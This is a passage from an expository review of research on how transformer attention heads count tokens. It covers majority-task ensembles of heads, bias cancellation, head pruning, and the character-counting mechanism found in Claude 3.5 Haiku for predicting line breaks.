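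The bound shows that K must increase with length to keep the error small. Shaffy and colleagues likewise find that the parameters of most of their softmax models with a regression read-out must grow with length. The effect of vocabulary is much less clear. The packing argument shows that some pair of embeddings is at most 2R/(T^{1/d} − 1) apart. Two vectors of norm R can never be more than 2R apart, so this limit is informative only if T^{1/d} > 2, or T > 2^d. With 16 dimensions, that requires more than 65,536 symbols. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a sharp limit at d = T.

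Yehudai and colleagues prove a stronger result for a different task, in which the model has to report the count of the most frequent token. That token isn't specified in advance, so attention can't filter out the others. For a one-layer transformer to do this task, the product of its embedding dimension, number of heads and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to T or L, whichever is smaller. This holds for weights of any size and for any feed-forward layer.

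Their proof uses sequences in which each half represents a set. If the sets share an element, its token occurs twice, and otherwise every token occurs once. A model that finds the highest count can therefore tell whether the sets overlap. In the worst case, the amount of information needed about the first half grows with the size of the sets, and all of it has to pass through the outputs of the attention heads.

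### Trained models and larger vocabularies

Yehudai and colleagues trained models with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on Query Count, using vocabularies of up to 512 symbols and sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens. They divided the error by the average count, because larger vocabularies make each token rarer. The error rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than a baseline that always guesses the average. With more dimensions, or more layers and heads, performance did not decline until the vocabulary was larger.

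The abstract describes a strict drop in performance at the theoretical threshold of d = T, but the results section shows a steady decline as the vocabulary grows. This fits a gradual increase in overlap better than a sharp limit. CountAttend also shows that suitable weights exist well beyond d = T, so the decline must partly reflect which weights training finds.

The results for the most frequent token support the same conclusion. With sequences of 50 tokens, models with three layers and three heads barely beat the baseline even with 16 symbols. These models had 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, at least as many as there were symbols. Yehudai and colleagues had proved that a one-layer solution exists in that case. It needs a feed-forward layer whose width grows with the square of the vocabulary, but they also describe a narrower version with two layers. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't be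 the main cause of the failure.

Models trained on 50-token sequences failed on longer sequences of up to 400 tokens. This failure is weak evidence about counting, because the models used learned absolute positional encodings and training never adjusted the vectors for the later positions.

Symbols that never occur in training have the same problem with ordinary embeddings. When Yehudai and colleagues instead gave every symbol a fixed random vector, the models could also count unseen symbols. A stored list can't contain symbols that were absent from training, so this suggests that these models compare tokens, but Yehudai and colleagues did not inspect the models to check. They also report that absolute error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew, but they had rejected that measure for the main experiment because it favours large vocabularies.

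Their tests of four pretrained language models, with two to four billion parameters, add little about vocabulary size because the arrays contained only two, four or eight different symbols, far fewer than the models' dimensions. All four models made larger errors on longer arrays, even though the longest had just 30 entries. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included much code, mathematics or synthetic logic data, did considerably better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2.

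## How attention heads weight tokens and how their outputs are combined in a majority task

Most of the mechanisms described so far need only one attention head per layer. Several heads in a layer could all do the same count, or they could divide the work, with one measuring the 1s, for example, and another the 0s. Zsámboki and colleagues trained models with 16 heads on their noisy majority task to find out which happens. They call heads that all solve the same task a pseudo-ensemble, after the machine learning term "ensemble", which means a group of models that predict the same thing and pool their answers.

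### Two tasks in one sequence

After the equals sign, the model outputs a label (4 for a majority of 1s, 5 otherwise) and then an end-of-sequence token. Zsámboki and colleagues call predicting the label the semantic task and predicting the end token the syntactic task. The training loss covers only these two tokens.

The model has one attention layer, no positional encodings and no feed-forward layer. Its embeddings have 32 dimensions, and each head has two. A linear output layer turns the 16 head outputs into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s are independent random draws from these ranges:

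| Data | Sequences | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | Number of 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7,000 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 0–100 |
| Validation | 1,500 | 101–150 | 101–150 | 0–150 |
| Test | 1,500 | 151–200 | 151–200 | 0–200 |

Every test input therefore contains more 0s and more 1s than any training input. About 2% of the test inputs are ties, because the numbers of 0s and 1s each take one of 50 values. The correct label is 4 for about 49% of the inputs and 5 for about 51%. A model that always writes the same label scores 49% or 51%, and one that gets only the ties wrong scores 98%. Both kinds of score recur in the results.

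### One head can do both tasks

The one-head solution that Zsámboki and colleagues wrote by hand handles both the label and the end token. They choose a large number N and use these embeddings:

| Token | Embedding |
|---|---|
| 0 | N |
| 1 | N + 1 |
| Equals sign | 1 |
| Labels 4 and 5 | N² |
| 2, BOS and end token | 0 |

Each token's query, key and value are all equal to its embedding. At the equals sign, the query is 1, so a 0 scores N, a 1 scores N + 1 and a 2 scores 0. After the exponential, a 1 has e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a 0, and a 2 has almost no weight. For n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, the head output is approximately

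$$\frac{n_0 N + e\,n_1 (N+1)}{n_0 + e\,n_1} = N + \frac{e\,n_1}{n_0 + e\,n_1}.$$

The fraction on the right is the share of attention that goes to the 1s. It is 0.731 when the 1s and 0s are tied, regardless of sequence length, and higher when the 1s are in the majority, so the output layer only has to compare the head output with N + 0.731. When N = 10, a sequence of 101 ones and 100 zeros puts the output about 0.002 above this threshold. Adding 200 twos would lower the output by only 0.0003.

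After the model has written a label, the query is N². The label's score with itself is N⁴, far higher than any other, so the head attends to the label alone and outputs about N². To score the end token, the output layer multiplies its input by 4 and subtracts 12(N + 1). With N = 10, the end token scores about −85 at the equals sign. After the label, it scores about 668, and the next best token scores 188.

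One passage in the paper mistakenly swaps the labels 4 and 5, and the appendix wrongly puts the output above the threshold when there are at least as many 0s as 1s. The output rises with the number of 1s, and the printed weights give the right labels. The swapped labels may come from a co-author's earlier master's thesis, *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers* (Fraknói, 2024, Eötvös Loránd University, Budapest), which studies the same problem with 4 as the label for ties and majorities of 0s.

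### How much weight a head should give to 0s and 1s

The hand-built head gives a 1 about 2.7 times the weight of a 0, but any positive ratio r would solve the task with exact arithmetic and a correctly placed threshold. In the share above, r replaces e. The share still depends only on the ratio of the two counts, as with the strings 10 and 1100, so it is r/(1 + r) for every tie and higher exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s.

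The ratio does affect how close the nearest inputs come to the threshold. The table compares 101 ones and 100 zeros with a tie.

| Weight of a 1 relative to a 0 | Share of 1s in a tie | Share with 101 ones and 100 zeros | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 |
| 2.72 | 0.7311 | 0.7330 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.9091 | 0.9099 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9902 | 0.0001 |

For a small lead, the margin is about r/(1 + r)² times the lead divided by n₀. The factor r/(1 + r)² peaks at r = 1 and is the same for r and 1/r, so weighting the 0s ten times as heavily shrinks the margin as much as weighting the 1s ten times as heavily. The margin halves when the input doubles in length and the lead stays at one.

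In the lecture *The linguistic power of LLMs*, Kornai (2025), another co-author, reports that models trained on strings of 20 to 100 symbols can reach 99% on strings of 200 to 300. He adds that only arithmetic precision limits perfect solutions. This agrees with the calculation above, since the tie point stays fixed and only the margin shrinks.

To find out what trained heads do, Zsámboki and colleagues measured two attention weight ratios at the equals sign, that of a 0 to a 1 and that of a 0 to a 2. They also measured each head's separation accuracy. This is the test accuracy of a new linear classifier that receives only the head's output and learns from the training set. The following heads all come from one trained model:

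| Head | Weight of a 0 relative to a 1 | Weight of a 0 relative to a 2 | Separation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 29 | 99% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 40 | 98% |
| 11 | 1.26 | 1,476 | 98% |
| 3 | 6.32 | 0.72 | 96% |
| 2 | 70 | 0.51 | 53% |
| 1 | 4,898 | 4,113 | 51% |

Heads 5, 0 and 11 are typical of the successful heads, which weight 0s and 1s about equally and give a 2 less than a tenth of that weight. Head 1 gives almost all its attention to the 0s, so its output is nearly the same point for every input that contains a 0. Only the 73 training sequences without 0s produce outputs away from that point. Head 2 ignores the 1s and compares the 0s with the 2s, which gives no information about the majority.

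### Noise need not hurt a two-dimensional head

Head 3 doesn't fit this pattern. It gives a 2 more weight than a 0 and almost nine times as much weight as a 1, but a linear classifier still labels 96% of the test inputs correctly from the head's output.

The reason may be geometric. Ignoring BOS and the equals sign, when an input has equally many 0s and 1s, their value vectors always average to the same point on the line between them. Adding 2s moves the output from this point towards the value vector of a 2. The outputs for all ties therefore lie on one straight line, whatever the input's length or number of 2s. Outputs for inputs with more 1s lie on one side of this line and those for inputs with more 0s on the other, so a linear classifier can separate them.

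For example, let all tokens have equal weight, and let the values be (−1, 0) for a 0, (1, 0) for a 1 and (0, 1) for a 2. With n tokens in total, n₂ of them 2s, the head output is

$$\left(\frac{n_1 - n_0}{n},\ \frac{n_2}{n}\right).$$

The sign of the first entry gives the majority. The 2s, which are noise, shrink this entry but don't change its sign, so the task remains possible. With 101 ones and 100 zeros, the first entry is 0.0050 if there are no 2s and 0.0025 if there are two hundred. If each of those 2s had ten times the weight of the other tokens, the entry would be about 0.0005.

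The method fails when the value vector of a 2 lies on the line through the other two value vectors but not at the tie point. For instance, if a 2 has the same value as a 1, the head counts it as a 1. In one dimension, all the values lie on a line, so a head that attends to the 2s must place their value exactly at the tie point, as in the earlier construction with values +1, −1 and 0. In two dimensions, almost any position works, although positions close to the line leave little margin.

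Measurements on 10,000 heads with random weights support this. Many of the heads separated the inputs reasonably well, and 1.3% did so perfectly. These heads had never learned to ignore the 2s, so at least some of them probably succeeded because of where their value vectors happened to lie. High separation accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a head learned anything about majorities.

### Editing the attention weights

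Zsámboki and colleagues manually changed the attention weights of trained heads, but not the value vectors. They kept only the attention from the equals sign to the 0s, 1s and 2s, chose the ratios among these weights, and fitted new classifiers.

With no attention to the 2s, all heads separated the inputs almost perfectly as long as a 0 had between a tenth and ten times the weight of a 1. Outside this range, average accuracy dropped sharply and the heads differed more from one another. The margin is a third of its maximum at a ratio of ten and a twenty-fifth at a ratio of a hundred. Ordinary computer arithmetic can easily resolve even the smaller margin, so the drop probably depends more on how precisely the classifier places its boundary.

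In a second series of experiments, 0s and 1s had equal weight and the weight of the 2s varied. Accuracy rose as the weight of the 2s fell, an effect Zsámboki and colleagues call huge. Fraknói did a similar experiment and concluded that the difference was not huge. In his plot, average accuracy stays above 90% even when each 2 has ten times the weight of a 0. His description fits the geometry better, since noise shrinks the margin but most heads can tolerate it.

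These edits show that good weight ratios are enough for almost any of the trained heads to succeed, including those that had failed. The edits don't establish that such ratios are necessary, and Fraknói says that successful heads can work without them.

### BOS and the last two percent

Attention to BOS and the equals sign can affect the answer for ties and near ties. Each of these tokens occurs exactly once, but softmax divides by the total weight, so their contributions to the head output shrink as the input grows. Zsámboki and colleagues treat these contributions as constant and therefore argue that attention to the two tokens makes no difference.

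Suppose a classifier learns from inputs with about 50 zeros. The share of ones is 0.5 in a tie and 51/101, or about 0.505, with a lead of one, so a sensible boundary is halfway between, at 0.5025. With 175 zeros and 176 ones, the share is only 0.5014, so the classifier treats a lead of one as a tie. With a lead of two, the share is 0.5028 and it labels the input correctly. Inputs with a lead of one make up about 2% of the test set, so mislabeling them would lower the score to 98%. This may be why so many successful heads score 98% or 99% instead of 100%.

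BOS can remove this error. Let every token have equal weight, with a value of 1 for a 1, −1 for a 0, −1/2 for BOS and 0 for everything else. The head output is then

$$\frac{n_1 - n_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}}{n},$$

where n now includes BOS and the equals sign. This is negative for every tie and positive for every lead of one, so a boundary at zero works at all lengths.

### Three ways to score a group of heads

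Separation accuracy measures what a new classifier can extract from a head. To measure what the model itself gets out of its heads, Zsámboki and colleagues use the output layer that training produced. It computes the score of token t as

$$z_t = \sum_i O_i \cdot w_{i,t} + b_t,$$

where O is the output of head i, w is a learned vector for that head and token, and b is a constant. Each head thus adds its own contribution to the score of each label. They compare three measures, which apply to any group of heads:

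- Separation accuracy, for a group, uses a new linear classifier that receives the outputs of all its heads side by side.
- Learned accuracy is the accuracy of the model's own output layer when the outputs of all other heads are set to zero.
- ROC AUC uses the group's contribution to the score of one label. It is the probability that a random input with this label gets a higher contribution than a random input with the other label. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means none. Zsámboki and colleagues compute it for both labels and take the higher value.

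A constant bias can lower a head's learned accuracy without changing its ROC AUC. If a head adds 5 to the score of label 4 on every input, the inputs keep the same ranking by that score, so the ROC AUC stays the same. But the model may then always choose 4, which can reduce the learned accuracy to chance level.

About half of the heads have a separation accuracy above 98%, about 40% are close to chance, and the rest lie in between. The exact numbers vary between runs. In three runs, 7, 8 and 5 of the 16 heads reached 98% after rounding. Groups of three or four heads are enough for almost perfect separation.

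Learned accuracy gives a very different result. In the main run, all heads but one score 50% on their own, and only two pairs score above 80%. Learned accuracy is high only when most of the heads are included, and perfect only with all 16. ROC AUC lies between the other two measures for single heads and comes close to separation accuracy for groups of three or four. Most heads therefore contribute useful information to the label scores, but their biases keep it from showing in the learned accuracy of single heads.

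An invented example with two heads shows how this can happen. Each number is one head's contribution to the score of label 4 minus its contribution to the score of label 5.

| | More 1s | More 0s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A alone | 5.1 | 4.9 | always 4 |
| Head B alone | −4.9 | −5.1 | always 5 |
| Both heads | 0.2 | −0.2 | correct |

Each head ranks the two inputs correctly, so each has a ROC AUC of 1, and a new classifier could tell the inputs apart using either head's output. But each head is biased, so on its own it gives the same answer for both inputs. Combining the two heads cancels their biases and gives the correct answer.

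Fraknói's thesis contains a case that looks much like this. In one run, a single head has a learned accuracy of 100%, but adding a certain second head lowers it to 58%. In another, two heads score 58% and 51% alone and 98% together. In a third, no head scores above 52% alone.

The learned accuracies in the paper's appendix are less precise than they appear because the test set is small. The plot labels describe it as 16 lines, and every score is a multiple of 1/16. A pair that is right 60% of the time could easily score 50% on so few inputs. The small test set can't explain the large gap between learned accuracy and separation accuracy, but it does make differences between individual pairs unreliable.

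### Where the biases come from

Zsámboki and colleagues attribute the biases to the syntactic task. The output layer has to balance the scores of the two labels and the end token. At the equals sign, one of the labels must have the highest score, and after the label, the end token must. Within a single head, the three contributions keep almost the same order at both positions, but the balance shifts towards the end token after a label. In five runs with 80 heads in total, 46% of single heads and 50% of pairs predicted the end token with a learned accuracy of 100%.

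These observations show that heads contribute to both tasks, but they don't explain why one head is biased toward label 4 and another toward label 5. The end token has to score lower than the correct label at the equals sign and higher than both labels afterwards, and a model can achieve this without any head being biased toward either label. A stronger test would be to train the same model on the label alone and see whether the biases disappear, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

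Biases of this kind can also arise without a second task. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, trained groups of neural networks to minimise the error of their averaged prediction. The networks developed opposing biases that cancelled in the average. On four regression datasets, subtracting each network's constant bias removed about half of the disagreement between the networks and left the average unchanged. Leaving out a few networks at test time greatly increased the error, because the remaining biases no longer cancelled.

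*Multi-head or Single-head?* (2021) points out that the output of a layer with eight attention heads is the sum of eight single-head outputs. The training loss depends only on this sum, so a head can favour one label as long as other heads or the constants b compensate. Even random starting weights would produce such biases, and training would not need to remove them from each head separately.

This explanation also predicts that heads will have low learned accuracy and high ROC AUC, and it doesn't depend on an end token. The results of Jeffares and colleagues don't prove it for attention heads, because their ensembles consisted of whole networks. But Fraknói's run with a perfect single head shows at least that the two tasks together don't force every useful head to have a damaging bias.

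### Do the heads form an ensemble?

Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that the heads behave as a pseudo-ensemble when counting. Their best evidence is that about half of the heads each contain nearly all the information needed for the label. Pairs of heads rarely do far better than single heads, as they would if one head measured the 0s and another the 1s. Most pairs that include a successful head score about the same as that head alone.

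The need for all 16 heads doesn't contradict this, because heads with the same function can depend on one another. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports a similar case in a four-head model that adds five-digit numbers. Two of the heads have identical attention patterns, but disabling either one increases the loss. The paper suggests that they split a single task.

The word "ensemble" fits the failed heads less well. In the main run, eight heads have a separation accuracy of 65% or less. The four best pairs among them are:

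| Pair | Each head alone | Both heads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 53% and 49% | 86% |
| 13 and 4 | 65% and 49% | 84% |
| 13 and 7 | 65% and 49% | 81% |
| 2 and 7 | 53% and 49% | 78% |

The attention weight ratios suggest why these pairs work. Heads 2 and 13 almost ignore the 1s and measure the 0s against the 2s. Heads 4 and 7 almost ignore the 0s, so they can only measure the 1s against the 2s. If every token a head reads has the same weight, the two types of head output

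$$\frac{n_0}{n_0 + n_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

As long as there is at least one 2, the second share is larger exactly when the 1s outnumber the 0s. Neither share gives the majority on its own, but a linear classifier can compare the two. This is very close to the cooperative solution that Zsámboki and colleagues describe as possible. Fraknói found an even clearer pair of heads, which score 50% and 51% alone and 98% together.

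Combining a failed head with a successful one can also improve accuracy. Head 5 has a separation accuracy of 99% alone and 100% together with head 13. Head 5 still gives the 2s some attention, and head 13 measures how many 2s there are relative to the 0s, so the classifier may be using head 13 to correct head 5. In another run, five heads that score 96% to 99% alone each reach 100% when paired with a head that scores 53% alone.

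All these results come from newly fitted classifiers, so they show which information is available, not how the model's own output layer uses it. They do show that describing every head as an attempt at the same task omits some of the information the heads contain.

Zsámboki and colleagues also offer a correlation as evidence that the heads act as an ensemble. They weight each head by the length of the difference between its output-layer vectors for the two labels, then compare the weighted average of the heads' separation accuracies with the accuracy of the whole model. Across checkpoints from four training runs, the correlation between the two is 0.72.

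A correlation of 0.72 means the weighted average accounts for about half of the variance in model accuracy. The checkpoints aren't independent, because they come from epochs 10 to 100 of the same four runs. If the heads and the model both improve during training, the two measures will correlate even if the model doesn't combine its heads as an ensemble would. The weighted averages in the plot range from about 0.76 to 0.90, while model accuracy reaches 1, so the model can do considerably better than its average head.

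The output layer's weights barely change during training, although an ensemble that made good use of its members would give more weight to the successful heads. The heads' separation accuracies change a great deal at first, and some very good heads become very bad or the reverse. After about 50 epochs, the division between good and bad heads is settled. Once the sum of all contributions gives the right answer, training puts little pressure on the output layer to favour the good heads.

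### Whether heads learn better together

Heads could also help each other during training. To test this, Zsámboki and colleagues trained one-dimensional heads, either singly or in groups of 64, and measured how many became good at separation.

| Embedding dimensions | Heads per model | Models | Heads at 98% or more | Perfect heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 100 | 74% | 17% |
| 8 | 1 | 100 | 48% | 9% |
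| 2 | 1 | 300 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 650 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 64 | 20 | 0.3% | 0% |

The first three rows show that training can find good one-dimensional heads if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With one-dimensional embeddings, training never found a perfect head, although the hand-built solution shows that one exists.

With two-dimensional embeddings, heads trained alone were perfect about eight times as often as heads trained in groups of 64. Zsámboki and colleagues conclude that joint training doesn't help the heads. The evidence from one-dimensional embeddings is very limited, since 0.6% of 650 heads is only four heads. The paper gives 1,920 as the total for the last row, but 20 models with 64 heads each have 1,280.

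Each head in a 64-head model has a success rate of only 2.0%, but with 64 heads the model contains on average about 1.3 that reach 98%, compared with 0.1 in a model with one head. Fraknói compared models with two-dimensional embeddings and found that those with 64 heads reached high accuracy about twice as often as those with one, even though a smaller share of their heads were good. Training many heads together can therefore make the average head worse but the model more reliable. This is plausible because a head trained alone has to solve the task for the loss to fall, while a head in a group can remain useless if others solve it.

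The theorem in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concerns a different task, although it seems to rule out learning of this kind. In that task, only a hidden subset of positions in a string of bits counts towards the majority. The model has to find out which positions these are, and its attention depends only on position. In the noisy majority task, the token itself shows whether it counts. The theorem also appears too strong as stated. With labels of +1 and −1, it puts the mean squared error close to 1 after any feasible amount of training. But if the hidden subset contains half of the positions, an untrained model that outputs +0.5 or −0.5, according to the majority of all the bits, has an error of about 0.75.

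### Training with many heads and keeping one

If many heads make training more reliable but one is enough for the task, a model could start with many and lose most of them during training. Fraknói tested this idea with a method called "halving heads". Whenever validation accuracy reaches 95%, the method permanently sets the outputs of the worse half of the remaining heads to zero and continues training. Four such steps reduce 16 heads to one.

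Fraknói tried ranking the heads by the separation accuracy of each head on its own and by Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide credit among the members of a team. A head's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the separation accuracy of a group, taken over all the orders in which the heads could join. A head that is useful only in combination with others can still receive credit this way. However, the method requires a score for every possible group, which means 16 groups for four heads but 65,536 for 16 heads, so he used it only on the smaller model.

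The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with a test accuracy of 100% on the label.

| Method | 32 dimensions, 16 heads | 8 dimensions, 4 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all heads | 34 | 9 |
| Halve by separation accuracy | 35 | 13 |
| Halve by Shapley value | not tested | 19 |
| Use one head from the start | 26 | 7 |

Models with one head and two-dimensional embeddings were perfect in 2 of 100 runs. Much of the improvement over these models comes from the larger embeddings, since using one head from the start gives 26 perfect runs with 32 dimensions. The gain from halving is smaller. Fraknói calls the difference between 19 and 9 significant, but with 100 runs each it is borderline, and the difference between 19 and 13 could easily be chance.

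Keeping all the heads is still the safer way to reach high but not perfect accuracy. All 100 runs with 16 heads reached at least 98%, as did 72 of the 100 runs with four heads, more than with any halving method.

After most halving steps, accuracy fell and then recovered. In some runs, the fall was large only after the last step, and in a few the model never fully recovered. Cancelling biases would produce this pattern, because removing heads also removes biases that had offset those of the remaining heads, and further training has to correct for the loss. The final models show that one trained head is enough for a perfect score on the label. Fraknói didn't measure accuracy on the end token, so we don't know whether these heads do both tasks, as the hand-built head does.

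## How heads in deeper models divide the work of counting

In the 16-head majority model, about half of the heads each contain nearly all the information needed for the answer. Studies of deeper models describe heads that each cover one part of the count, so only the sum of their outputs covers all of it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) gives the most detailed account, based on research at Anthropic on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

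### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts have lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, a model needs to know how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. For example, if lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42, adding a space and the word "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line.

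Haiku reads tokens, which vary in length and average about 4.5 characters, so it has to add up their different lengths to count characters. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

Averaging the model's internal vectors in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gives points along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A curve works better than a straight line because the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. On a line, the vectors for high counts would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart, and layer normalization would then remove most of the differences in length.

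### How straight outputs add up to a curve

Each of the important first-layer heads produces outputs that lie almost on a straight line. Let u be the direction of a head's line and f(c) the distance its output has moved along that line when the count is c. The sum over all heads h is

$$\sum_h f_h(c)\, u_h .$$

If every head had the same function f, the sum would be f(c) times a fixed vector, which is another straight line no matter how many heads are added. The sum forms a curve only if different heads respond to different ranges of the count.

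In the following invented example, three heads write in perpendicular directions, and each head's output rises from 0 to 1 over a different 40-character range.

| Characters so far | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of the head outputs moves along three edges of a cube in turn, by 1/40 for each additional character. A single head with the same maximum output would have to cover all 120 characters, so its output would move by only 1/120 per character. Three heads writing in the same direction could also move the sum by 1/40 per character, but the sum would reach a length of 3 instead of about 1.7. In Haiku, the heads' ranges overlap, so the path bends smoothly instead of turning sharp corners.

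### How attention changes along the line

The heads respond to different ranges because their attention changes at different distances from the last newline, the token that marks a line break. At the start of a line, each head attends only to that newline. After a certain number of tokens, its attention starts to spread over the most recent tokens, and the newline's share falls to zero.

One of the heads attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output favours counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses those from 30 to 80. It stops attending to the newline completely only once the line has at least about eight tokens, and its output then favours a count of about 40. In between, the head blends the two outputs, so its output moves along the straight line between them.

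This gives an estimate based on the number of tokens, and the head then adjusts it for their length. The output shifts towards counts from 10 to 35 if the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, and towards higher counts if they have five or more. Once the head no longer attends to the newline, only the length of the latest tokens can make its output differ between a line of 15 tokens and one of 30. Heads that attend to the newline for longer cover those higher counts.

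Gurnee and colleagues also describe a simplified head that adds up characters directly. Each token since the newline gets a fixed attention weight α, and the newline gets the rest. The newline has a value of 0, and every other token has a value equal to its number of characters. If α is 0.05, three tokens with 5, 3 and 6 characters produce an output of 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. The newline is a bias token, like BOS in the earlier constructions. This head works for at most 1/α = 20 tokens, because the newline's weight has then fallen to 0. The head also needs positional information to keep α fixed. If the newline and the other tokens had fixed scores, each new token would reduce the weight of all the others.

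To measure how well the real heads count, Gurnee and colleagues summed the heads' outputs and compared the result with 150 learned vectors, one for each count. They took the count of the best-matching vector as the prediction. The predictions from five first-layer heads had an R² of 0.93, meaning they accounted for 93% of the variance in the true count.

The evidence that the heads correct for token length comes from the weights, which shift the estimate in opposite directions for short and long tokens. The R² alone doesn't show this, because the number of tokens since the newline could predict the number of characters almost as well. If token lengths varied independently, with a mean of 4.5 characters and a standard deviation of 2.5, that prediction would have an R² of about 0.94 for character counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of this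 analysis because attention affects the representation of the count four times as much as they do.

### What the second layer adds

Second-layer heads repeat the procedure, but the tokens they attend to already carry a first estimate of the count, so these heads can use that estimate as well as the token lengths. Their outputs are also curved from the start, because the vectors they average already lie along a curve.

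Eleven heads from the first two layers together reach an R² of 0.97, which reduces the unexplained variance from 7% to 3%. Both the depth and the number of heads change in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the second layer. Other measurements do show a gradual improvement with depth. The vectors that represent nearby counts become less alike with each of the first four layers. Classifiers trained on the output of the second layer still have a typical error of five characters, or about one token.

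### Comparing the count with the line width

Knowing that a line has 42 characters is useful only if the model also knows the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens. Later heads compare the two numbers, and the curve makes this comparison possible. A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle. The count i becomes (cos iθ, sin iθ), and the width k becomes (cos kθ, sin kθ). If the head rotates the count by an angle of εθ, the dot product of the two vectors is

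$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big).$$

The dot product is highest when ε characters remain, whatever the line width, as long as the numbers don't go all the way round the circle. If single numbers replaced the vectors, the dot product would be a multiple of ik, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

Haiku has several of these boundary heads, each with a different offset ε. One produces similar outputs when 5 and when 17 characters remain, so a model with only this head would confuse the two. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output again lies almost on a straight line, but their sum follows a two-dimensional curve with roughly even steps.

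### What the interventions on Haiku changed

To test the representation of the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain the curve. This greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. In the aluminum example, they also replaced the part of the internal vectors that represents 42 characters with the average for another count, which changed whether the model predicted a newline.

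Both interventions act on the sum of the heads' outputs, so they show that later layers use the count but don't test what each counting head contributes. The account of each head's contribution is based on the heads' weights, attention patterns and outputs.

Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in files that list code changes. In a third experiment, Gurnee and colleagues inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. These heads then divided their attention between @@ and the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. When Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters, most had only a moderate effect, and the pairs that drew more attention from the heads tended to reduce the newline's probability more. The bracket-counting models fail in a similar way when the number of their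 bias tokens changes.

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can only look for the same mechanism in other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* does this with 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It reports features (directions in the internal vectors) that, like those in Haiku, respond most strongly at particular positions in the line. But with only one line width, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to about 150, so a feature that peaks at one position could represent either number.

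### Finding items one at a time

Haiku has to predict the line break immediately, but a model can also write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare these two ways of counting in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*. They trained two transformers from scratch, each with four layers, eight heads per layer and about 12.7 million parameters. They trained each model only once, for 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step.

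Each input names three target characters and then gives 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The answer is the total number of times the targets appear, from 1 to 10. One model gives the count directly. The other first copies out every target it finds, in order and without numbering them, and then gives the count. On 100 new inputs, the direct model was right 21% of the time and the listing model 95%.

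The heads that attend to many targets at once are in the first layer of the direct model, while the heads that attend to the next target are in the last layer of the listing model. The last layer makes sense for these next-target heads because a head can find the next target only if its query contains information about how far the list has got, and earlier layers can supply that information.

Shan and colleagues also tested where the final count can be read from the model's internal vectors. They averaged the vectors for each count and assigned new vectors to the nearest average. In the direct model, this gave the right count at most 24% of the time, in the last layer. In the listing model, it reached 99% in the second layer when the list was correct. Early in training, the count could already be read this way while the model's own answers were still mostly wrong.

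The list makes the final count easier because the model has to count at most ten items, with only separators between them. But each item adds two tokens, so the count can also be worked out from the length of the list. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show whether the model counts items or measures length.

| What the researchers disabled | Accuracy measured | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
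| Four heads that attend to many targets (direct model) | Final count | 7% | 15% with other heads disabled |
| Eight heads that attend to the next target (listing model) | Next target | 68% | 77% with other heads disabled |
| One second-layer head (listing model) | Final count | 45% | 79% to 94% with other heads of that layer disabled |
| Vectors of the written list (listing model) | Final count | 59% | 95% with nothing disabled |
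| Vectors of the targets in the input, at the answer (listing model) | Final count | 95% | 95% with nothing disabled |

The first two differences are small, at about eight inputs each. The single second-layer head has a much clearer effect. When the model writes a target, this head attends to the separator just before it, from which the model looked up that target. Shan and colleagues suggest that the head carries information from the search into the list. Heads in this model seem to have different functions. The last two rows show that the model no longer needs the original targets once the list is complete. Disabling the list leaves its tokens in place, so the list's length may explain why accuracy stays as high as 59%.

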